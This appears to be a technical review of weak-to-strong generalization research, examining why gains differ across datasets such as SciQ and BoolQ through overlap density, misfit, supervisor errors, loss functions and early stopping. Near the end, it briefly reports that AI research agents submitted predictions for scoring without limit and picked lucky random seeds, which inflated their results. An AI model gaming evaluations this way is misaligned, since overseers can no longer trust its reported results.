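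The results for individual pairs suggest that much of the variation is in whether the student's answers tend to match the supervisor's or the ceiling's when the two differ. With each of the four supervisors, Qwen2.5 7B had the highest accuracy of the three students on items that only the ceiling gets right, and the lowest or joint lowest on items that only the supervisor gets right. Gemma 2 9B showed the opposite pattern.

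Even the remaining 14 points may not come from the supervisor. The ceiling's predictions are probably less confident on the items it gets wrong, so another copy of the large model might get many of them right after training on different examples. To check, a researcher could train a second ceiling on true labels for the student's half of the data and score it on the same 3% of items. Only the student's lead over this second ceiling would be evidence of transfer.

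The items that only the supervisor gets right are too few to matter much on average. The student gets 42.2% of them right, which adds about 1.2 points to its score, compared with about 7.2 points from the items that only the ceiling gets right. A student's lead over its supervisor therefore comes much more from knowledge that only the student has than from knowledge that only the supervisor has. Low similarity between the two models could still matter, but probably because it indicates datasets where the student already knows the answers to many items that the supervisor gets wrong.

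### Overlap density

A student can correct its supervisor's errors only if it can learn how from the weak labels. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, propose that this learning depends on particular training examples. Like Oh and colleagues, they distinguish easy patterns from hard ones that only the student can use.

The film review "Terrible. I laughed once, when the projector broke" contains an easy pattern, the word "terrible", and a hard one, the joke. The supervisor labels the review correctly because of the word, and the student can learn from that label that such jokes signal a negative review. The student can then classify a review that contains only the joke, whose label the supervisor would have to guess.

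| Type of example | Weak label | What the student can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-only | Mostly right | The easy pattern, which the supervisor already knows |
| Hard-only | Close to a guess | Very little, because the label is unreliable |
| Overlapping | Mostly right | The hard pattern |

*Overlap density* is the share of overlapping examples. Under this account, a student with 5,000 weak labels and an overlap density of 20% has only 1,000 useful examples of the hard pattern, because easy-only and hard-only examples don't count. In a simulation, adding overlapping examples raised the student's accuracy, mainly on hard-only test items, while adding more of the other two types did not improve it.

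Real texts don't come with these types marked, so Shin and colleagues estimate them in four steps:

1. Record the supervisor's confidence in each weak label.
2. Sort the examples by confidence and find the point where the values change most clearly. Classify everything below it as hard-only.
3. Compare the last-layer activations of each remaining example with those of every hard-only example. The highest absolute cosine similarity is its overlap score.
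4. Sort the remaining examples by this score and find a second change point. Classify those above it as overlapping and those below it as easy-only.

The procedure doesn't use true labels. It assumes that a supervisor has low confidence when it finds no easy pattern, and that overlapping examples resemble hard-only ones because they share the hard pattern. Both assumptions hold in the mathematical model that Shin and colleagues analyse, where detection gets worse as the noise and the number of dimensions grow. With real text, a supervisor could also have low confidence because an example is ambiguous or mislabelled. If the supervisor is overconfident, the procedure would miss hard-only examples.

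### Overlap in 19 datasets

Shin and colleagues tested the idea on 19 datasets with EleutherAI's pair of models. They trained linear probes instead of fine-tuning the models. For each dataset, they built training sets of a fixed size and varied the share of overlapping examples from 0 to 100%. In general, the student's accuracy rose with that share. They describe three regimes:

- With low overlap, the student scores below its supervisor.
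- With medium overlap, it scores about the same or slightly better.
- With high overlap, it approaches the ceiling.

The low-overlap regime could explain a clearly negative gain. The student has too few examples of the hard pattern, and it also trains on bad labels for hard-only examples, which can make it worse at using the easy pattern.

Shin and colleagues show the accuracies for each dataset only in charts, but they print the average number of examples of each type over 20 repetitions. The table converts these counts to percentages for ten of the datasets.

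| Dataset | Weak labels | Easy-only | Hard-only | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Polarity | 5,000 | 15% | 8% | 77% |
| CoLA | 2,028 | 6% | 22% | 72% |
| DREAM | 2,541 | 10% | 31% | 59% |
| BoolQ | 3,053 | 19% | 30% | 50% |
| CosmosQA | 5,000 | 12% | 40% | 48% |
| SciQ | 4,837 | 17% | 37% | 46% |
| QuaRTz | 833 | 36% | 22% | 42% |
| HellaSwag | 5,000 | 10% | 59% | 31% |
| ANLI (round 2) | 5,000 | 35% | 37% | 28% |
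| PAWS | 5,000 | 36% | 51% | 13% |

If these counts decide the regime, PAWS and QuaRTz are the most likely to fall in the low-overlap one, because PAWS has the lowest density and QuaRTz has only about 350 overlapping examples in total. EleutherAI's code leaves the QuaRTz student with 833 weak labels, far fewer than the 2,700 that OpenAI's conversion rules would suggest, so a replication can have even less data for an already small dataset.

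Overlap density doesn't explain the best-documented differences between datasets. SciQ, CosmosQA and BoolQ have almost the same density, at 46%, 48% and 50%, but with GPT-2 supervising Qwen-14B, their PGRs were 0.46, 0.21 and 0.04. The number of overlapping examples doesn't explain the differences either. BoolQ has the fewest, at about 1,540, and the lowest PGR, but CosmosQA has slightly more than SciQ (2,390 against 2,240) and less than half its PGR. This comparison counts against overlap as an explanation but isn't conclusive, because the densities and PGRs come from different pairs of models, and an example that is hard for one supervisor may be easy for another.

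More overlap should not always produce a larger gain. If every example were overlapping, the supervisor would label nearly all of them correctly and leave the student little to improve. Gains come from hard-only test items, on which the supervisor can only guess. If the test items have the same mix of types as the training items and the supervisor gets half of the hard-only ones wrong, the largest possible absolute gain from the hard-only items is about 4 points on Amazon Polarity and 30 points on HellaSwag, although Amazon Polarity has more than twice the overlap density. Overlap is more likely to predict PGR than absolute gain, because PGR adjusts for the available improvement.

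Within a single dataset, the experiment also confounds overlap with label accuracy. The detection procedure removes the examples on which the supervisor is least confident before it looks for overlap, so increasing the share of overlapping examples also makes the weak labels more accurate. On SciQ, about two thirds of the examples outside the overlapping group are hard-only, and on HellaSwag 86% are. A student trained without overlapping examples learns mostly from labels the supervisor was unsure about, so it would probably do badly even if easy and hard patterns did not affect the gain.

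Replacing overlapping examples with easy-only ones would separate the two effects, because the supervisor is confident about both types. SciQ has about 830 easy-only examples, enough to train one student on them and another on the same number of overlapping examples. If the labels are equally accurate and the student trained on overlapping examples learns more, overlap matters. Shin and colleagues made this kind of comparison only with artificial data.

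The hypothesis is also hard to refute in its present form. Shin and colleagues attribute the low-overlap regime either to a shortage of overlapping examples or to errors in detecting them, so if a student fails on a dataset with plenty of detected overlap, the detection could always be at fault. HellaSwag may be such a case, because a supervisor that scores close to chance gives little information about which examples are hard. Checking the detected types independently, for example by comparing the supervisor's accuracy on each, would make a failure easier to interpret.

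Overlap density may be more useful for choosing data than for explaining differences between benchmarks. Shin and colleagues split each dataset into two sources, with overlap densities of 90% and 10%, and had an algorithm choose which source to sample in each of 25 rounds. On Amazon Polarity and DREAM, students trained on the algorithm's choices did better than students trained on random choices. They caution that this won't happen everywhere, and the more accurate labels in the high-overlap source could again be part of the reason.

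### Misfit

Some of the mathematical work on weak-to-strong generalization links the gain to how far the trained student departs from its supervisor. Mulgund and Pabbaraju prove such a relation for classification. They measure misfit with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Under certain conditions,

supervisor's loss − student's loss ≥ misfit − *e*

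where both losses compare the predictions with true labels and *e* is an error term. The student's output is a weighted mixture of *k* simple classifiers, and *e* shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.8. The misfit on that item is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. With an average misfit of 0.09, a supervisor loss of 0.60 and a negligible error term, the student's loss can be at most 0.51.

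The proof is geometric. The student's internal layers are frozen, so it can form only a limited set of classifiers. The proof treats this set as a region with no dents or holes, which contains the true classifier but not the supervisor's. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the supervisor. In ordinary geometry, that point is closer than the supervisor to every other point in the region, including the true classifier. The student's squared distance from the true classifier is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the squared distance between student and supervisor. Mulgund and Pabbaraju show that the same rule holds for KL divergence if the student's probabilities come first in the formula, which is why they reversed the usual loss.

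In GPT-2 experiments on BoolQ, SciQ, CosmosQA and Amazon Polarity, larger students had higher misfit (disagreement with their supervisor) and lower test loss. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that larger students repeat fewer of their supervisors' errors.

However, misfit was consistently larger than the gain (the reduction in loss), while the theory says it should be no larger, apart from the error term. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute this to the theory's assumption that the student's region contains the true classifier. The assumption was false, since even students trained on true labels kept a substantial test loss. When they replaced the true labels with the predictions of the best student trained on true labels, misfit and gain matched much better. This supports the mathematics, but a researcher with a table of accuracies needs to know the gain on the true labels.

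The experiments also compare student sizes within each dataset, so they don't test whether datasets with more misfit have larger gains. Four datasets are too few to test this well, since a correlation across four points must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. And the theory concerns loss rather than accuracy. A student can reduce its loss by becoming less confident in wrong answers without correcting any of them, which could explain why accuracy on BoolQ didn't improve as the loss fell.

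There are good reasons to doubt that the relation carries over to full fine-tuning. When all of the student's weights can change, it may be able to reproduce the supervisor's classifier exactly. Misfit is then 0, and the formula guarantees only that the student does no worse than the supervisor. Full fine-tuning also uses the ordinary loss, and nothing ensures that the classifiers a whole network can form make up a convex set.

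The linear probes that Burns and colleagues trained on true labels fell 10 points short of full fine-tuning, so a frozen student often can't form the true classifier. A student with many trainable weights is more likely to be able to form it, but also more likely to copy the supervisor.

A student can have high misfit and still gain nothing. If it trains badly and answers at random, it disagrees with its supervisor on about half of a balanced yes/no test set. The theory rules this out by assuming that training has found the best possible fit to the weak labels, but a researcher with an unexplained result can't assume that it has.

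The three measures also differ in when a researcher can calculate them and what data they require:

| Measure | When it is available | Needs true labels |
|---|---|---|
| CAPA | Before the student trains on weak labels | Yes, to adjust for accuracy |
| Overlap density | Before the student trains on weak labels | No |
| Misfit | After training | No |

Misfit therefore can't predict which dataset will show a gain. At most, it could estimate a trained student's gain without true labels, but the failed size prediction makes that unreliable for now. CAPA can be used to forecast gains, but only with a labelled validation set.

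### Simulated supervisor errors

All of the evidence so far is either correlational or from experiments that change several things at once. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that showing causation would require making a model less similar to its supervisor without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably. Burns and colleagues changed the labels instead, which is easier than changing the model, in their experiments with simulated supervisors.

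Burns and colleagues concluded that students gain more when the supervisor's errors are harder to imitate. In the experiments already described, random errors were the hardest to imitate and produced a much more accurate student than a real weak model's errors did. Putting the supervisor's verdict in the prompt made its errors the easiest to imitate and almost eliminated the gain. In each comparison, the true labels and the accuracy of the weak labels stayed the same. This is the strongest evidence that the supervisor's errors can cause differences in the gain, though Burns and colleagues describe the experiments as initial and did not compare named datasets.

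A student can easily learn some errors that it didn't make before training. Suppose a supervisor wrongly answers "yes" whenever a passage is longer than 200 words. A capable student doesn't make this mistake before training, so its CAPA with the supervisor could be low, and Goel and colleagues would expect a large gain. But text length is easy to detect, so the student could learn the rule from the weak labels and make the same errors. CAPA can't distinguish this supervisor from one that makes equally many errors at random.

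BoolQ could be a natural example of errors that are easy to imitate. If most of GPT-2's weak labels on it are "yes", nearly all of the supervisor's errors are on questions whose answer is "no". The student can then reproduce them by answering "yes" more often, whatever the passage says. On SciQ, GPT-2's errors probably depend on which scientific facts it lacks, which is a much more complicated pattern for another model to learn.

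Researchers could measure how easy the errors are to imitate on every dataset, before any fine-tuning of the student:

1. Train one linear probe on the student's frozen activations with the weak labels, and another with the true labels for the same items.
2. On new items, find the ones that the supervisor gets wrong.
3. Calculate the share of these errors that each probe repeats.
4. Subtract the second share from the first.

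The second probe provides a baseline for errors on hard items, as the ceiling model did in the earlier check for imitation. If the error structure explains the spread, datasets with a larger difference should have lower PGRs with the same pair of models, and SciQ should show a smaller difference than BoolQ. No one has published this measurement across a set of named datasets. It would require only the weak labels, the true labels and one pass of each item through the student.

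## Whether the training recipe explains the spread

A student that can copy its supervisor's errors may not do so if its loss discourages copying, if training stops early, or if most of its weights stay frozen. Published studies differ on all three choices. A choice adds to the spread between datasets when it raises the gain on one dataset and lowers it on another.

### How the confidence loss works

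The confidence loss that Burns and colleagues introduced has two terms:

loss = (1 − *α*) × CE(student, weak label) + *α* × CE(student, student's own rounded prediction)

CE is cross-entropy, the standard loss for fitting labels. The first term pulls the student towards the weak label, and the second pulls it towards its own current answer, rounded to yes or no. The weight *α* rises steadily from 0 during the first 20% of training, so the student starts by learning only from the weak labels. *α* then stays at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The cut-off for rounding is the batch median, which assumes balanced classes.

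The two terms are equivalent to a single training target that mixes the weak label with the student's rounded prediction. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.5, the student's prediction rounds to 0.

| Loss | Target for "yes" |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 |
| Confidence loss, *α* = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4 |
| Confidence loss, *α* = 0.75 | 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2 |

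Once *α* reaches 0.5, the target for an item can't favor the supervisor's answer over the student's, however confident the supervisor is. Only training on other items can still change the student's answer. The loss therefore helps the student keep its correct answers if it has learned the real task by the end of the warm-up, but helps it keep its mistakes if it has learned something else.

For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Burns and colleagues report almost perfect generalization on many datasets. With smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and on some datasets it helped little or did harm. The median PGR can therefore rise while the spread widens, because PGR approaches 1 on some datasets and barely changes or falls on others.

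### Sixteen improvements and five losses

The confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of EleutherAI's 21 usable datasets. EleutherAI's one-sided paired t-test, which compares the average change with its standard error, gave *p* = .135. Its one-sided Wilcoxon test, which ranks the changes by size and compares the ranks of the increases and decreases, gave *p* = .079.

A sign test uses only the count. If the loss made no difference, each dataset would be a coin toss, and the probability of at least 16 improvements out of 21 would be

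27,896 / 2²¹ ≈ .013

The sign test is significant but the Wilcoxon test and t-test are not, which suggests many small improvements and a few large losses. The Wilcoxon *p*-value of .079 implies that the five losses have an average rank of about 15 and the sixteen improvements about 10, where rank 21 is the largest change. The t-test *p*-value of .135 implies that the standard deviation of the changes is about four times their mean. The average effect therefore poorly predicts the effect on any single dataset.

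Some of that variation is noise from the test sets and training runs. The sign test is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it was chosen in response to the count of 16 and because EleutherAI tried three modified losses. Correcting only for the three tests would raise the p-value from .013 to about .04.

The other two losses also targeted the student's confidence. One left the student's predictions unrounded, which turns the second term into a penalty on uncertainty. The other used plain cross-entropy but skipped every item the student was already confident about. EleutherAI found none of the three convincingly better than cross-entropy.

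### The same losses on named datasets

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows which datasets gain and which lose. The table gives the percentage-point change in the Qwen-14B student's accuracy when another method replaces ordinary fine-tuning.

| Method | SciQ (GPT-2) | BoolQ (GPT-2) | CosmosQA (GPT-2) | SciQ (Qwen-1.8B) | BoolQ (Qwen-1.8B) | CosmosQA (Qwen-1.8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
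| Confidence loss | +4.3 | −3.7 | +1.4 | +1.4 | +1.7 | 0.0 |
| Product loss | +3.7 | −4.9 | +1.4 | +1.3 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| Adaptive loss | −3.9 | −3.1 | −4.2 | +1.5 | +0.9 | −1.2 |
| Reverse KL | +0.6 | +0.4 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +1.8 | +1.1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | +2.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.7 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| Selective training | +5.4 | +2.8 | +3.1 | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

The product loss multiplies the two models' probabilities to form the target, and the adaptive loss adjusts its weighting during training. Reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon measure the distance between the student's probabilities and the weak labels in other ways. Selective training uses the student's own labels for questions it can probably answer correctly and smooths the weak labels for the rest.

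If each test set has 1,000 items and two students disagree on about 10% of them, each change has a standard error of about 1 point. Most of the changes with Qwen-1.8B could therefore be noise, but the contrast between SciQ and BoolQ with GPT-2 is too large to be noise. The confidence loss raised the student's accuracy by 4.3 points on SciQ and lowered it by 3.7 on BoolQ, although GPT-2 itself is about 65% accurate on both. This widened SciQ's lead in PGR from 0.42 to 0.72.

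BoolQ's uneven split between yes and no answers might make the median a poor cut-off, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same loss seemed to help on BoolQ when Qwen-1.8B was the supervisor. The student may also learn so little about the task from GPT-2's BoolQ labels during the warm-up that the loss then reinforces wrong answers. Saving the student's predictions at the end of the warm-up would test this. If the explanation is right, they should be much less accurate on BoolQ than on SciQ.

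The same results show how much of the spread the training method explains. They form a grid of seven methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, and three datasets for each supervisor. An analysis of variance of the PGRs gives:

| Share of the variance in PGR | GPT-2 | Qwen-1.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between datasets | 82% | 69% |
| Differences between methods | 11% | 21% |
| Methods that suit particular datasets, plus noise | 6% | 11% |

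The choice of dataset matters much more than the choice of method here. But with only three datasets, this result comes mostly from SciQ's consistently high PGR. All seven methods also use the same student, number of passes and set of trainable weights, so the grid can't show how much those choices matter.

### Confidence on preference data

Changing the loss can also improve results on one dataset and worsen them on another that looks similar. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned six pairs of GPT-2 and Qwen models on two sets of preference data, where the model judges which of two responses is better. On HH-RLHF, where students scored 66 to 71%, the confidence loss beat cross-entropy for all six pairs, by 0.6 points on average. On CAI-Harmless, where students scored 93 to 97%, it did worse than cross-entropy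 for five of the six pairs, though mostly by less than 0.4 points.

Reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the student's prediction and the weak label, also did better for all six pairs on HH-RLHF and worse for five of six on CAI-Harmless. The pairs share models and data, so the twelve comparisons for each loss aren't independent. A plausible reason is that an accurate supervisor makes few errors, so making the student more confident corrects little and can reinforce the student's own mistakes.

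Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the student's expected loss. Other things being equal, the bound falls as the student's predictions become more confident. It also contains a residual term, which vanishes if those predictions match an average over the supervisors that could have trained the student. This term isn't guaranteed to be equally small on every dataset, so confidence can help in general and still hurt performance on a particular dataset, which limits what the theory can predict.

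Their second experiment changed only the supervisor's confidence. They moved every label towards 0.5 without moving any across it, so a "yes" at 0.9 could become a "yes" at 0.5004. Accuracy dropped rapidly with ordinary cross-entropy but stayed high with reverse cross-entropy. Two datasets with equally accurate supervisors could therefore differ in gain because one supervisor is less confident, and reverse cross-entropy should reduce that difference.

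### When training stops

A student can overfit to its supervisor's systematic errors within a single pass over the training data, as happened with the ChatGPT preference data. Its accuracy on true labels then falls while its fit to the weak labels keeps improving.

Early stopping should limit the damage, but it can select a checkpoint from after the peak in true accuracy. The validation items also have weak labels, so learning the supervisor's systematic errors raises the student's validation score.

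To measure how much performance was lost, Burns and colleagues also used true labels to decide when to stop training, which they call "cheating" because the simulated human supervisor wouldn't have them. On the NLP tasks, this gave a PGR about 0.15 higher than at the end of training and 0.10 higher than stopping with weak labels. Weak-label stopping therefore recovered only about a third of the possible improvement. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the gain from stopping with true labels instead of weak ones was 0.15 with ordinary fine-tuning, but only about 0.05 with the confidence loss. The benefits of the stopping rule and the loss partly overlap, so their separate effects can't be added together when a study changes both.

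The best checkpoint scores highest partly by luck, so its measured accuracy tends to be too high. Suppose a student's true accuracy has levelled off, but its measured accuracy varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of ten independent measurements will be about 0.8 points too high on average. That adds 0.04 to PGR when the performance gap is 20 points and 0.15 when it is 5. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their best accuracies may be slightly overstated for this reason.

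The benefit of early stopping probably varies by dataset, but no study reports it for individual named datasets. Burns and colleagues plot training curves for some anonymized datasets and report the effect as a median.

More direct evidence comes from artificial labels. For each dataset, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate as a real supervisor by flipping different true labels:

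- random items
- the longest or the shortest items
- the items on which the ceiling model was least confident
- the items on which it was most confidently right

Performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between these sets. When the errors were on the longest items, the student overfitted to them much faster than to a real supervisor's errors. When the errors were random, it often kept improving throughout training. If supervisors make easily learned errors on one dataset and scattered errors on another, two passes over the data could be too many for the first and too few for the second.

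The amount of data matters too. Oh and colleagues prove that a student with abundant weak labels can beat its supervisor if training stops early. In their simulations, further training often reduced the student's accuracy to about the supervisor's level or lower. With a moderate number of labels, the student could beat its supervisor without early stopping. Training for a fixed number of passes through the data could therefore favour smaller datasets for reasons unrelated to their content.

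A researcher can measure the effect of training length by setting aside some items with true labels and scoring every checkpoint on them. The best checkpoint is then scored again on the separate test set, so that lucky results on the first set don't inflate its final score. If the BoolQ student's score peaks early and then falls while the SciQ student's does not, the length of training explains part of the difference between the datasets.

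### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and probes

Burns and colleagues found no improvement over full fine-tuning when they tried LoRA at several ranks, although training fewer weights should make it harder for a student to copy its supervisor. Training a linear probe before the rest of the model didn't help either, and stronger weight decay or dropout gave no significant improvement. These experiments were preliminary and not fully tuned, and Burns and colleagues don't report the effects by dataset. No one has published a table that compares full fine-tuning and LoRA on named datasets with the same pair of models.

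Linear probes are the extreme case because they leave the pretrained model unchanged. When Burns and colleagues used probes for the supervisor, student and ceiling, the overall trends resembled those of fine-tuning. But a PGR from probes measures the share of a different gap, since both the supervisor and the ceiling have changed. Methods that work with probes also don't always work as well in fine-tuning. Simple losses that reward any confident prediction helped with probes, but in fine-tuning they generally did less well than the main confidence loss. The experiments on overlap density used only probes, so their results may not carry over to fine-tuning either.

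EleutherAI's two probes on Llama 3 8B did badly on many datasets but beat the fine-tuned student on a few. The effect of their settings also varied by dataset. Averaging more neighbours made the nearest-neighbour probe steadily worse on most datasets but gradually better on some. The logistic probe worked best with one particular penalty, "when it works at all". Using earlier or later layers didn't help. Using a single setting for all datasets will therefore favour some of them.

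EleutherAI also used the probes to clean the training data. It dropped the roughly 10% of items on which the probe disagreed most with the weak label. It also tried TopoFilter, which uses nearest neighbours to find mislabelled items and removed more than 10% of items on seven datasets. In the relabelling experiments, it trained the student on the probe's predictions instead of the supervisor's. All of these methods did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training.

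Filtering improves the weak labels only if the discarded ones are wrong more often than the labels overall. For example, if 100 labels are removed from a set of 1,000 that is 80% accurate, the remaining labels are 83.3% accurate when 50 of the discarded ones are wrong, but 78.9% accurate when only 10 are. Accuracy stays the same when 20 are wrong. A probe that detects wrong labels well on one dataset but poorly on another can therefore improve the first set of labels and damage the second.

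Removing wrong labels may not produce a better student. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports that it can also lower the quality of the remaining questions, which leaves students weaker on hard questions. The paper's main experiments use mathematics problems, so the size of this effect on text classification is unknown.

Finally, EleutherAI had the trained student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels, for two rounds. This didn't consistently improve PGR, even though the new labels should be better than the originals if the student is more accurate than its supervisor.

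### Methods tuned on one dataset

A recipe tuned on one dataset may exploit a feature that other datasets lack. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test of this, in which AI agents searched for weak-to-strong training methods on a set of chat preferences. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best earlier method that two researchers had tuned by hand.

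In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues then applied two of the agents' best methods to new yes/no datasets about whether a mathematics answer or a piece of code is correct. They could retune the settings but not change the methods.

| Method | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the chat data | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The best method kept nearly all of its PGR on mathematics and about half on coding. Wen and colleagues attribute the second method's failure to its heavy reliance on the student's answers before training, which were much weaker on code. They also tried one of the top methods on chat data with Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, where it improved the score by 0.5 points, within the noise.

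The chat results are probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit and sometimes selected random seeds that scored well by chance. Wen and colleagues also warn that the mathematics and coding data contain shortcuts. For example, the most common answer to a mathematics problem is often right. Even so, the drop on coding shows that tuning a method on one dataset can create a difference between datasets that a less specialized method wouldn't produce.

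Selective training transferred better between similar tasks. The method depends on a classifier that predicts whether the student knows the answer, and this classifier trains on true labels from another dataset. Training the classifier on CosmosQA, Winogrande or ARC (a set of science exam questions) changed the student's accuracy by less than 1 point on SciQ and by less than half a point on BoolQ. But the classifier trained on ARC had an ROC AUC of only 0.48 on mathematics problems, no better than chance.

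OpenAI's study has a similar risk because Burns and colleagues tuned their methods on only eight of the 22 datasets. Readers can at least check in the charts whether the confidence loss helped more on those eight than on the other 14.

### What to hold fixed

Gains on two datasets are comparable only if both use the same training recipe, which sometimes means setting a value by the same rule rather than using the same number.

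| Recipe detail | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|
| Loss | The formula, *α*, the warm-up and the rule for the cut-off |
| Weak labels | Soft or hard labels, and any filtering or relabelling |
| Stopping | The validation labels, the score and how often to check it |
| Trainable weights | All weights, LoRA at one rank, or a probe, for both student and ceiling |
| Learning rate and other settings | One value for all datasets, or an equally thorough search on each |
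| Access to true labels | None for choosing the student's settings, on any dataset |

Datasets of different sizes can't be trained for both the same number of passes and the same number of updates, because at a given batch size a larger dataset takes more updates per pass. The safest approach is to run the comparison once with equal passes and once with equal updates, and see whether the ranking of the datasets changes.

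Ordinary cross-entropy on unfiltered soft labels is the best baseline because it has the fewest settings that could suit one dataset by accident. A second set of runs with the confidence loss would show how much each dataset's PGR depends on the recipe. If SciQ's PGR is 0.4 higher than BoolQ's under one loss and 0.7 higher under the other, it is fairly safe to rank SciQ above BoolQ, but the size of the gap depends on the loss.
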